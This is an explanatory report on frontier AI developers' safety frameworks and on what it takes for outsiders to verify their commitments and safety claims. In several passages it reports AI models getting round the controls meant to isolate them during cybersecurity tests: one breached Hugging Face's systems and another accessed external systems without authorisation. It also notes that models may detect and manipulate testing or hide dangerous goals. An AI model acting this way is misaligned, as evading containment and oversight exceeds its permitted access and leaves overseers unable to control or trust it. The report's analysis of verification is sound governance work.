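# Practice and verification in frontier AI safety commitments

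## What are AI safety commitments, and what does verifying one involve?

AI safety commitments are public promises by frontier developers about how they will handle the severe risks of their models, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a system that its makers can no longer control. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of these promises now appear in safety frameworks, which the companies write and publish themselves. Verifying a commitment means gathering enough evidence for someone outside the company to judge whether the company kept it. Giving outsiders good reason to believe that a company kept a commitment can be harder than keeping it.

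In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the protections in place. It intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". Anyone can check online whether a report appeared, but it is much harder to tell whether the report was candid. A reader would need the test results, logs and internal objections behind the text, and most of those stay inside the company.

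### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might become able to do that would call for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

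A threshold is useful only if someone tests whether a model has reached it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after release. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the protections fall short.

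The protections are safeguards, which limit what users can get from a model, and security measures, which protect the model's weights. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who had them could run the model without the safeguards.

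The remaining parts of a framework cover reporting and decision-making. An Anthropic Risk Report has to cover the threats considered, the test results, the protections, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

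Some commitments bind a company more firmly than others, even within one document. Anthropic, for example, now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Some verification problems start when commitments are drafted, because no amount of access will help a checker verify a promise that rules nothing out.

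### How the commitments came about

The idea that AI developers should make checkable statements is older than the frameworks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from the ethics principles that dozens of AI organisations had adopted by then. These principles were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company acted on them. Airline passengers, the paper points out, trust the laws, institutions and technology around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. The paper asked developers to make "verifiable claims", defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. It proposed ways to support such claims, from third-party audits to secure hardware, but noted in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified.

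In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in eight points. Among other things, the companies agreed to test models internally and with outside experts, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text does not appoint anyone to check whether the companies keep the commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, according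 to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

That same month Anthropic published the first version of its policy, which was the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Four developers agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

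Only a few companies had frameworks before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a framework before the following summit, in France, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Under the literal wording, a company could keep this last promise by explaining that outsiders take no part.

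*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, some months after the French summit. According to GovAI, these voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Promises, claims and evidence

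A commitment is a statement that a developer will do something, while a safety claim is a statement that something is true, for instance that a safeguard works or that a risk is low. Brundage and colleagues counted both as claims in 2020, but the difference matters to a checker, because verifying a commitment means establishing whether the company did what it said it would, while verifying a safety claim means establishing whether the claim is true. The promise to publish a Risk Report is a commitment, but the report itself consists largely of claims. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misalignment (models acting on goals that their developers did not intend) argues for eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's modelling of threats is sufficient. Anthropic could keep its commitment by publishing the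 full report on time even if all eight claims were false.

Many commitments contain an implicit factual claim. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. To find out whether a company kept that promise, a checker has to know whether the risks were below the threshold. This requires evidence about the model and its safeguards, because it cannot be determined from records of meetings and signatures.

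Adherence and adequacy also differ. Adherence is whether a developer did what its framework says, and adequacy is whether doing so is enough to keep the risk acceptable. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, which lists four shortfalls that the company judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. The late tests broke a rule but probably harmed nobody. The weak tests are more worrying, because a test that underrates a model can make it seem to be below a threshold it has crossed, even when the developer follows the procedure.

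Anthropic then lengthened the interval from three months to six, reasoning that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but it also means that some conduct that broke the old rule would satisfy the new one. Readers can therefore learn little from a clean record of adherence unless they know what the rule was.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how wide the gap can be between what a company does and what outsiders can verify. Anyone could check that the report met its publication deadline. The policy allows at most 30 days between the date that a report covers and its publication, and this one covered the period to 15 July and appeared exactly 30 days later, on 14 August. Outside readers had no way to check the rest. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the company's disclosure that its biological weapons classifiers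 had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

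Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, when the gap was still open. The February verdict may have been candid but mistaken if nobody at the company then knew about the gap, but if somebody knew and left it out, the verdict was neither candid nor accurate. The published words would be the same in both cases, so an outsider would have to look at what staff knew and when to tell them apart. To find the gap itself, an outsider would have had to look at the traffic.

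Brundage and colleagues explain the difficulty of verification using a scheme from safety engineering, in which an argument links a claim to the evidence for it. Readers of a published risk report get the claims, the arguments, and only the evidence the company selected.

### Who checks, and what the words mean

Specialists sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, people check their own work, as when a developer's staff check its Risk Report. In a second-party check, the checker has a direct stake in the result, as when a bank tests a model before buying access to it. In a third-party check, the checker works for neither side and has no stake in the outcome. A research institute with no financial tie to the developer can fill this role.

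Four further words describe what a check produces or what stands behind it.

| Term | Meaning | With a used car | With a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A formal statement that something is true or that someone met a requirement | The seller signs a declaration that the car has never been in a crash | The developer declares that it left out nothing important |
| Audit | A structured check of conduct or claims against a stated standard | An inspector compares the service records with the maker's schedule | An outside body compares the report with internal test results and with the contents that the framework requires |
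| Certification | A formal decision by an authorised body that a product, process or company meets a standard | A test centre issues a certificate of roadworthiness | An authorised body decides that the developer's reporting process meets a published standard |
| Accreditation | A recognised authority's finding that a checker is competent and independent | A transport authority approves the test centre | A recognised authority approves the auditor |

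Self-attestation is a developer's own statement about its conduct, and most of what the public knows about adherence to safety frameworks has come from such statements. Accreditation covers only the checker, so an accredited car test centre can still pass a bad car. Each added layer of checking changes whom people have to trust. A car buyer who relies on the test centre no longer has to believe the seller, but does have to believe the test centre and whoever accredited it.

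Writers on AI use terms such as "review" and "audit" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues use "review" when a company volunteers to have its adherence to its own framework checked, and "audit" for more formal checks, often against legal duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" much more broadly, to cover both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An evaluator, by contrast, is a body that tests models or assesses risk and reports its own judgement, with or without a standard to compare the result against.

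An external review may check only whether a company followed its procedures. Anthropic, for example, commits to commissioning a third-party review of its policy about once a year, but the policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the right officers approved it, but would not assess whether the report's conclusions were sound.

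### Who needs the answer

Governments need the most detail, because they may have to act on it. A minister or regulator wants to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and whether its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, and may need to know before the model is released. The Seoul signatories agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, some of the information they could not publish.

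A customer that builds on a model, such as a hospital or software firm, needs to know that the protections in the last Risk Report exist in the product it is paying for and are still in place. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They also include investors and insurers among those with money at stake.

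Developers want to know whether their competitors are really taking on the burdens they promised to. Homewood and colleagues observe that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so one company's unverified claims can influence another's decision. Good evidence that a rival is taking precautions could also ease the pressure to release a model before testing it.

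People inside the developer may also need verification. Homewood and colleagues count board members, senior managers and employees on other projects among those who cannot see whether the people responsible are following the framework. Anthropic promises to give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. They are well placed to notice omissions from the public version, and to report them if they know whom to tell and can do so safely.

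The public has the least access and would bear much of the harm in a catastrophe. Few people could use the raw test data, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore doubt that fuller disclosure alone is enough for ordinary readers. These readers need a plain conclusion from someone competent who has seen the evidence, and enough information about that person's access and independence to decide how much to trust the conclusion.

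## Which commitments can a company keep whatever its rivals do?

A company can publish a report on time whatever its competitors do. Holding back a dangerous model is harder, because a competitor may release a similar one a few weeks later. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to reflect this difference, and withdrew the policy's best-known promise.

### From a promise to pause to a table with three columns

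The first version, of September 2023, tied capability thresholds to required sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

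The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to any case where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections while pressing the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

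Version 3.0 introduced the split between Anthropic's own plans, which the company intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, and its recommendations for the industry. It lists the two side by side for each of four capability thresholds. Two of the four rows appear below, much shortened.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls | Make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
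| A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Pursue unconventional security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess the models' alignment, improve internal red-teaming, and publish the findings in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that even users backed by a top-tier state will not gain significant help towards a catastrophe, that malicious insiders will not either, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own |

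In the weapons row, Anthropic's plan nearly matches the industry recommendation. The company has had the ASL-3 protections in place since May 2025 and expects to satisfy the recommendation continuously, though it gives no guarantee because attackers adapt. The difference is much larger in the research row, where Anthropic could finish every task in its plan without achieving the result the recommendation calls for. The recommended security is roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which GovAI describes as protection against theft of the model weights by state-level adversaries.

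By July, Anthropic had made four smaller revisions. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page in early December 2026. Under this version, the research threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level.

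*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The row with the wide gap now describes the company's situation.

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Much of Anthropic's plan in the research row comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. If it misses a goal, it has to report the failure, but it does not have to stop training or withhold a model.

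In February 2026 Anthropic set one such target, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, at defeating its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it had run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

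That is much more concrete than the old promise to meet an undefined ASL-4. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, which GovAI likens to a company grading its own homework.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main justification is that it faces a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who held back alone would lose. The danger to society depends on all developers' models together. If a careful developer stops to build protections while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one falls behind and can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" and presents the change as preparation for it.

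In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. A company that paused on such evidence would have struggled to persuade governments or competitors to join it, particularly as American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

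Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it mainly as a way to fix design flaws. He argued that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, possibly for years, so there was great pressure to find otherwise. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The policy had pushed many teams to cooperate on the weapons classifiers, but the demands of ASL-4 were so far out of reach that they created little urgency. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to the policy.

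The point about pressure is persuasive, and one decision shows why it matters. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The determination may well have been right, but readers couldn't tell whether it was sound or merely convenient, and a company under that kind of pressure may not always know either. Removing the penalty is one way to relieve the pressure. Another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would have kept the promise in place.

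### The case against the change

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic withdrew a binding promise as the time to honour it approached. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and will add to them only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. A short appendix sets out the conditions.

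GovAI's analysts at first took a rather negative view because they thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and doubted that a Risk Report in which the company admitted high risk but defended deployment would provoke the same reaction. They became more positive after comparing the options. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have fallen behind or used the exit, and using the exit would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. The analysts preferred that it drop the promise openly, especially as it was not lowering any protection already in place.

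Part of GovAI's reasoning was that Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. If so, the rewrite reduced safety less than it seemed to, but people had been relying on a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. GovAI also thought the company could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

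### What rivals made impossible and what they made costly

Rivals cannot prevent a company from pausing. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to enact than a coordinated one. Anthropic objected that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

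Five months later Anthropic did some of this alone. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It would use the time to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. According to Constantin, the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that a security incident had prompted it.

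The delay gave rivals time to gain ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of a year or more.

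Another part of the same announcement gives a better measure of how much competition limits caution. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be while its rivals don't have to wait.

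To show that some of the old security requirements might be impossible to meet alone, Anthropic cites RAND's finding that Security Level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But the requirement that moved into the industry column was Level 4. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. His claim is that a company would have to give up a great deal of progress, not that the task is impossible. The task is hard because of the attackers, but competitors make it harder by leaving less time and because they may try to steal the weights themselves. Anthropic notes that developers under a common safety regime would not have to guard against theft by one another,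 so an agreement would make the requirement easier to meet.

Under its old policy, Anthropic also promised to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, identifying the main risks of misalignment and explaining how it had reduced them. A company can write such a case whatever its rivals do. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold. But the science may be too weak to make an affirmative case convincing, and under the old policy an unconvincing one could have meant a pause, with all its disadvantages. Anthropic also gave up specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead because it found such lists too rigid, not because of its rivals.

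By Anthropic's own account, its old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The company had never promised to keep the total risk from AI low, which rivals can make impossible for any one company. The collective-action argument gives a reason to think that keeping the narrower promise might do little good, or even some harm, but it does not show that Anthropic was unable to keep it. A very long pause is a less clear case, because a company that sat out several years could lose the revenue and staff it needs to remain a frontier developer.

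How much good a lone promise does also depends on whether others follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which, for example, recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Some evidence supports this. The frameworks spread after Anthropic published the first one, and some companies have also adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. These measures were fairly easy to copy, but a long pause would be harder to match, and Karnofsky expected at least some competitors to treat one as an opportunity.

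OpenAI has also held back training, but that is poor evidence of imitation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training and slowed some releases that autumn, but neither stopped entirely.

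### What OpenAI and Google do when a rival takes risks

OpenAI added a clause about its rivals to its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

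The clause closely resembles the exit in Anthropic's second version. Both let a company relax its high standards because another company has low ones. OpenAI's conditions limit how far the standards can fall, but an ordinary reader could observe only one of them, the public acknowledgement. The other three depend on OpenAI's own assessments, including one of a competitor's model and safeguards.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

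Google DeepMind's position is less explicit. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, is built around "critical capability levels", its name for dangerous thresholds. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before any model can be broadly deployed. Google DeepMind also acknowledges, according to the same summary, that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, which is the premise Anthropic's argument starts from. As summarised, though, the acknowledgement includes no procedure for lowering safeguards and leaves open what Google DeepMind would do if a rival went without them. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement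 but its governance section as thin, with much left to internal judgement.

### Keeping a promise alone and proving it

Companies have made some commitments that they can keep without their rivals and some that they can't. In both groups, outsiders can check whether a company kept some of the commitments but not others.

| | Outsiders can check it from public information | Checking it requires access inside a company |
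|---|---|---|
| **The company can keep it whatever rivals do** | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models |
| **What it requires depends on rivals** | If Anthropic defends going ahead partly on the ground that other companies' models already pose high risks, its Risk Report will compare its models and safeguards with theirs | If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, it will still keep them at a more protective level |

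Anthropic can keep the 14-day wait without anyone else's cooperation, but the wait is very hard for outsiders to check. They do not know when a training run ended or what Anthropic's researchers ran on its computers in the following two weeks, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The delay to pretraining is also hard to check because, unlike a release, the start of training is visible only to someone with access to the company's computing records.

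By contrast, readers can check Anthropic's promised comparison with its competitors, even though the duty arises only because of the risks those competitors create. The same report should contain both the argument that triggers the duty and the comparison that fulfils it, though redactions could hide parts of either. The comparison may lack detail, since Anthropic promises only to set out what it knows, which depends partly on what its competitors disclose. OpenAI's promise is the hardest of the four to verify, because a checker would have to compare OpenAI's safeguards with another company's and might need access to both.

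Leaving aside its exit clause, Anthropic's old promise to pause was like the 14-day wait in that the company could keep it whatever its rivals did, but outsiders could not easily check it. They had to take Anthropic's word on whether a model had crossed the threshold. The rewrite removed that promise and added duties to publish, which are much easier to check but do not by themselves hold back any model.

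## Which safety claims cannot be settled from inside the company?

Anthropic can check its 14-day wait against its own computing records, so the only difficulty is convincing everyone else. Other safety claims are harder to settle because the company's staff may be mistaken or because the answer depends on what a rival is doing. Some claims cannot be settled with current methods, however much access a checker has.

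### What stands in the way

A company may know that it has kept a safety commitment but be unable to prove it to outsiders. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly when staff report a possible breach of its policy, to document what it finds, and to update its board every quarter. The people who handle these reports know whether this happens, but Anthropic could hardly publish the files, which might expose staff who reported in confidence. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes the same problem for claims about how a company trained a model. A developer may have examined its training thoroughly, but much of the evidence is trade secrets. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that an independent reviewer look at the secrets and report only the conclusion.

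A company can also sincerely believe a safety claim that is wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims that the company could use to argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, including that people and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions, and that the system denies the model the means to do harm. Both claims would have been wrong in the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal cybersecurity tests the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or every other use of a model with tools. This gap may or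 may not have contributed to the breach.

Incentives help create such blind spots. OpenAI estimates that its new, wider monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it extended the monitoring and secured its research systems. According to Apollo Research, developers study their training runs mainly to fix capability and usability problems. If a flaw doesn't show in the product, the teams responsible have little commercial reason to look for it and, in Apollo's impression, very little time.

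In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that another model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. But by September Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Some claims depend on information held by other companies. Anthropic says in an appendix to its policy that it would delay development as needed if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. If it instead has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own models, it will match or exceed their precautions. Anthropic admits that it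 will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither a search of its own files nor a reviewer with access to Anthropic alone would help. This now matters in practice because the policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold.

Finally, some claims cannot be settled by anyone at present, because no method for settling them exists. An outside reviewer can confirm only how carefully a company looked. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers of the most powerful models to make a strong argument that training has not given those models dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. For the less demanding threshold that covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects to meet its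 own recommendation but gives no guarantee, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, as an aspiration for AI. It acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

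### How much a company's word is worth

A hypothetical example shows why a company's statement may add little. Suppose 1,000 companies each promised to test every model before release, and 800 did. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that it kept its promise at 80 percent.

Suppose that 99 percent of the companies that kept the promise say they did, and that 90 percent of those that broke it say the same. An outside reviewer then examines all 1,000 and reports adherence for 95 percent of the companies that kept the promise and 30 percent of those that broke it.

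| | Among the 800 that kept the promise | Among the 200 that broke it | Chance that the favourable statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it kept the promise | 792 | 180 | 792 out of 972, or about 81% |
| The reviewer says the company kept it | 760 | 60 | 760 out of 820, or about 93% |

The company's own assurance raises the figure by about one percentage point, while the reviewer's raises it by thirteen, even though the reviewer is slightly worse than the companies at recognising real adherence.

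The reason is easier to see in odds, where an 80 percent chance that the company adhered is 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often the statement appears when it is true to how often it appears when it is false. For the company, that ratio is 99 to 90, or 1.1, which raises the odds only to 4.4 to 1. For the reviewer, it is 95 to 30, or about 3.2, which raises them to nearly 13 to 1.

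This calculation does not depend on sincerity. Companies that lie about their failures could produce the 90 percent, but so could companies that never lie and notice only one in ten of their failures, and the statement is equally weak in both cases. An honest company could make its assurance more informative by detecting more of its failures. If it found and admitted half of them, its assurance would raise the figure to about 89 percent, provided that readers had good reason to believe it did so.

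An admission should change a reader's estimate much more than an assurance does. With the original rates, 8 of the companies that kept the promise and 20 of those that broke it do not say that they kept it. For a company in this group, the reader should lower the estimated chance that it kept the promise from 80 percent to about 29 percent. Finding out how often real developers have admitted failures requires checking their record.

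A reviewer's advantage can also disappear. If the reviewer saw only what the company had selected, and so passed 90 percent of the failures, a favourable report would again leave the reader at 81 percent. Where no existing test can separate true claims from false ones, the ratio is close to 1 for everyone, including independent reviewers.

### Ten clauses and what it would take to check them

The table below sorts ten clauses by what someone would need to check them. Five come from Anthropic's current policy and five from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties and said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since announced a rewrite, which may change its five clauses.

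| What a check requires | Clause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Anthropic will publish any new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, with a record of the changes | Anyone can compare the versions |
| Public information | For major deployments, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for deploying | Readers can see whether each item appeared, although OpenAI may redact or summarise |
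| Company records | Anthropic will share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees | A distribution list would settle it |
| Company records | OpenAI will run its automated capability tests on every covered model before deployment and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group | Dated results and the group's papers would show whether it did |
| Deep access | Anthropic will collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems | A checker has to compare the logs with the systems themselves to find out what is missing |
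| Deep access | OpenAI will test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what an attacker could get from it | A checker has to try to get more out of that version than OpenAI did |
| Judgement | Anthropic will obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important | People who have read the whole report may disagree about what is important |
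| Judgement | OpenAI will deploy a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The framework gives no number for how much risk may remain |
| Methods that do not yet exist | Anthropic recommends a strong argument that training has not given a model dangerous goals, or that it is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Tests of behaviour cannot reliably separate a model without such goals from one that hides them |
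| Methods that do not yet exist | OpenAI may rely on the claim that a model "consistently applies human values in novel settings" | No set of tests covers situations that nobody has thought of |

Some clauses could fit more than one category. Checking Anthropic's logging promise takes more than records. The contractor platforms that ran without classifiers also had logging off, so a reviewer who read only the logs would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI publishes its reasons, as it promised, but whether those were the real reasons depends on what people inside the company thought.

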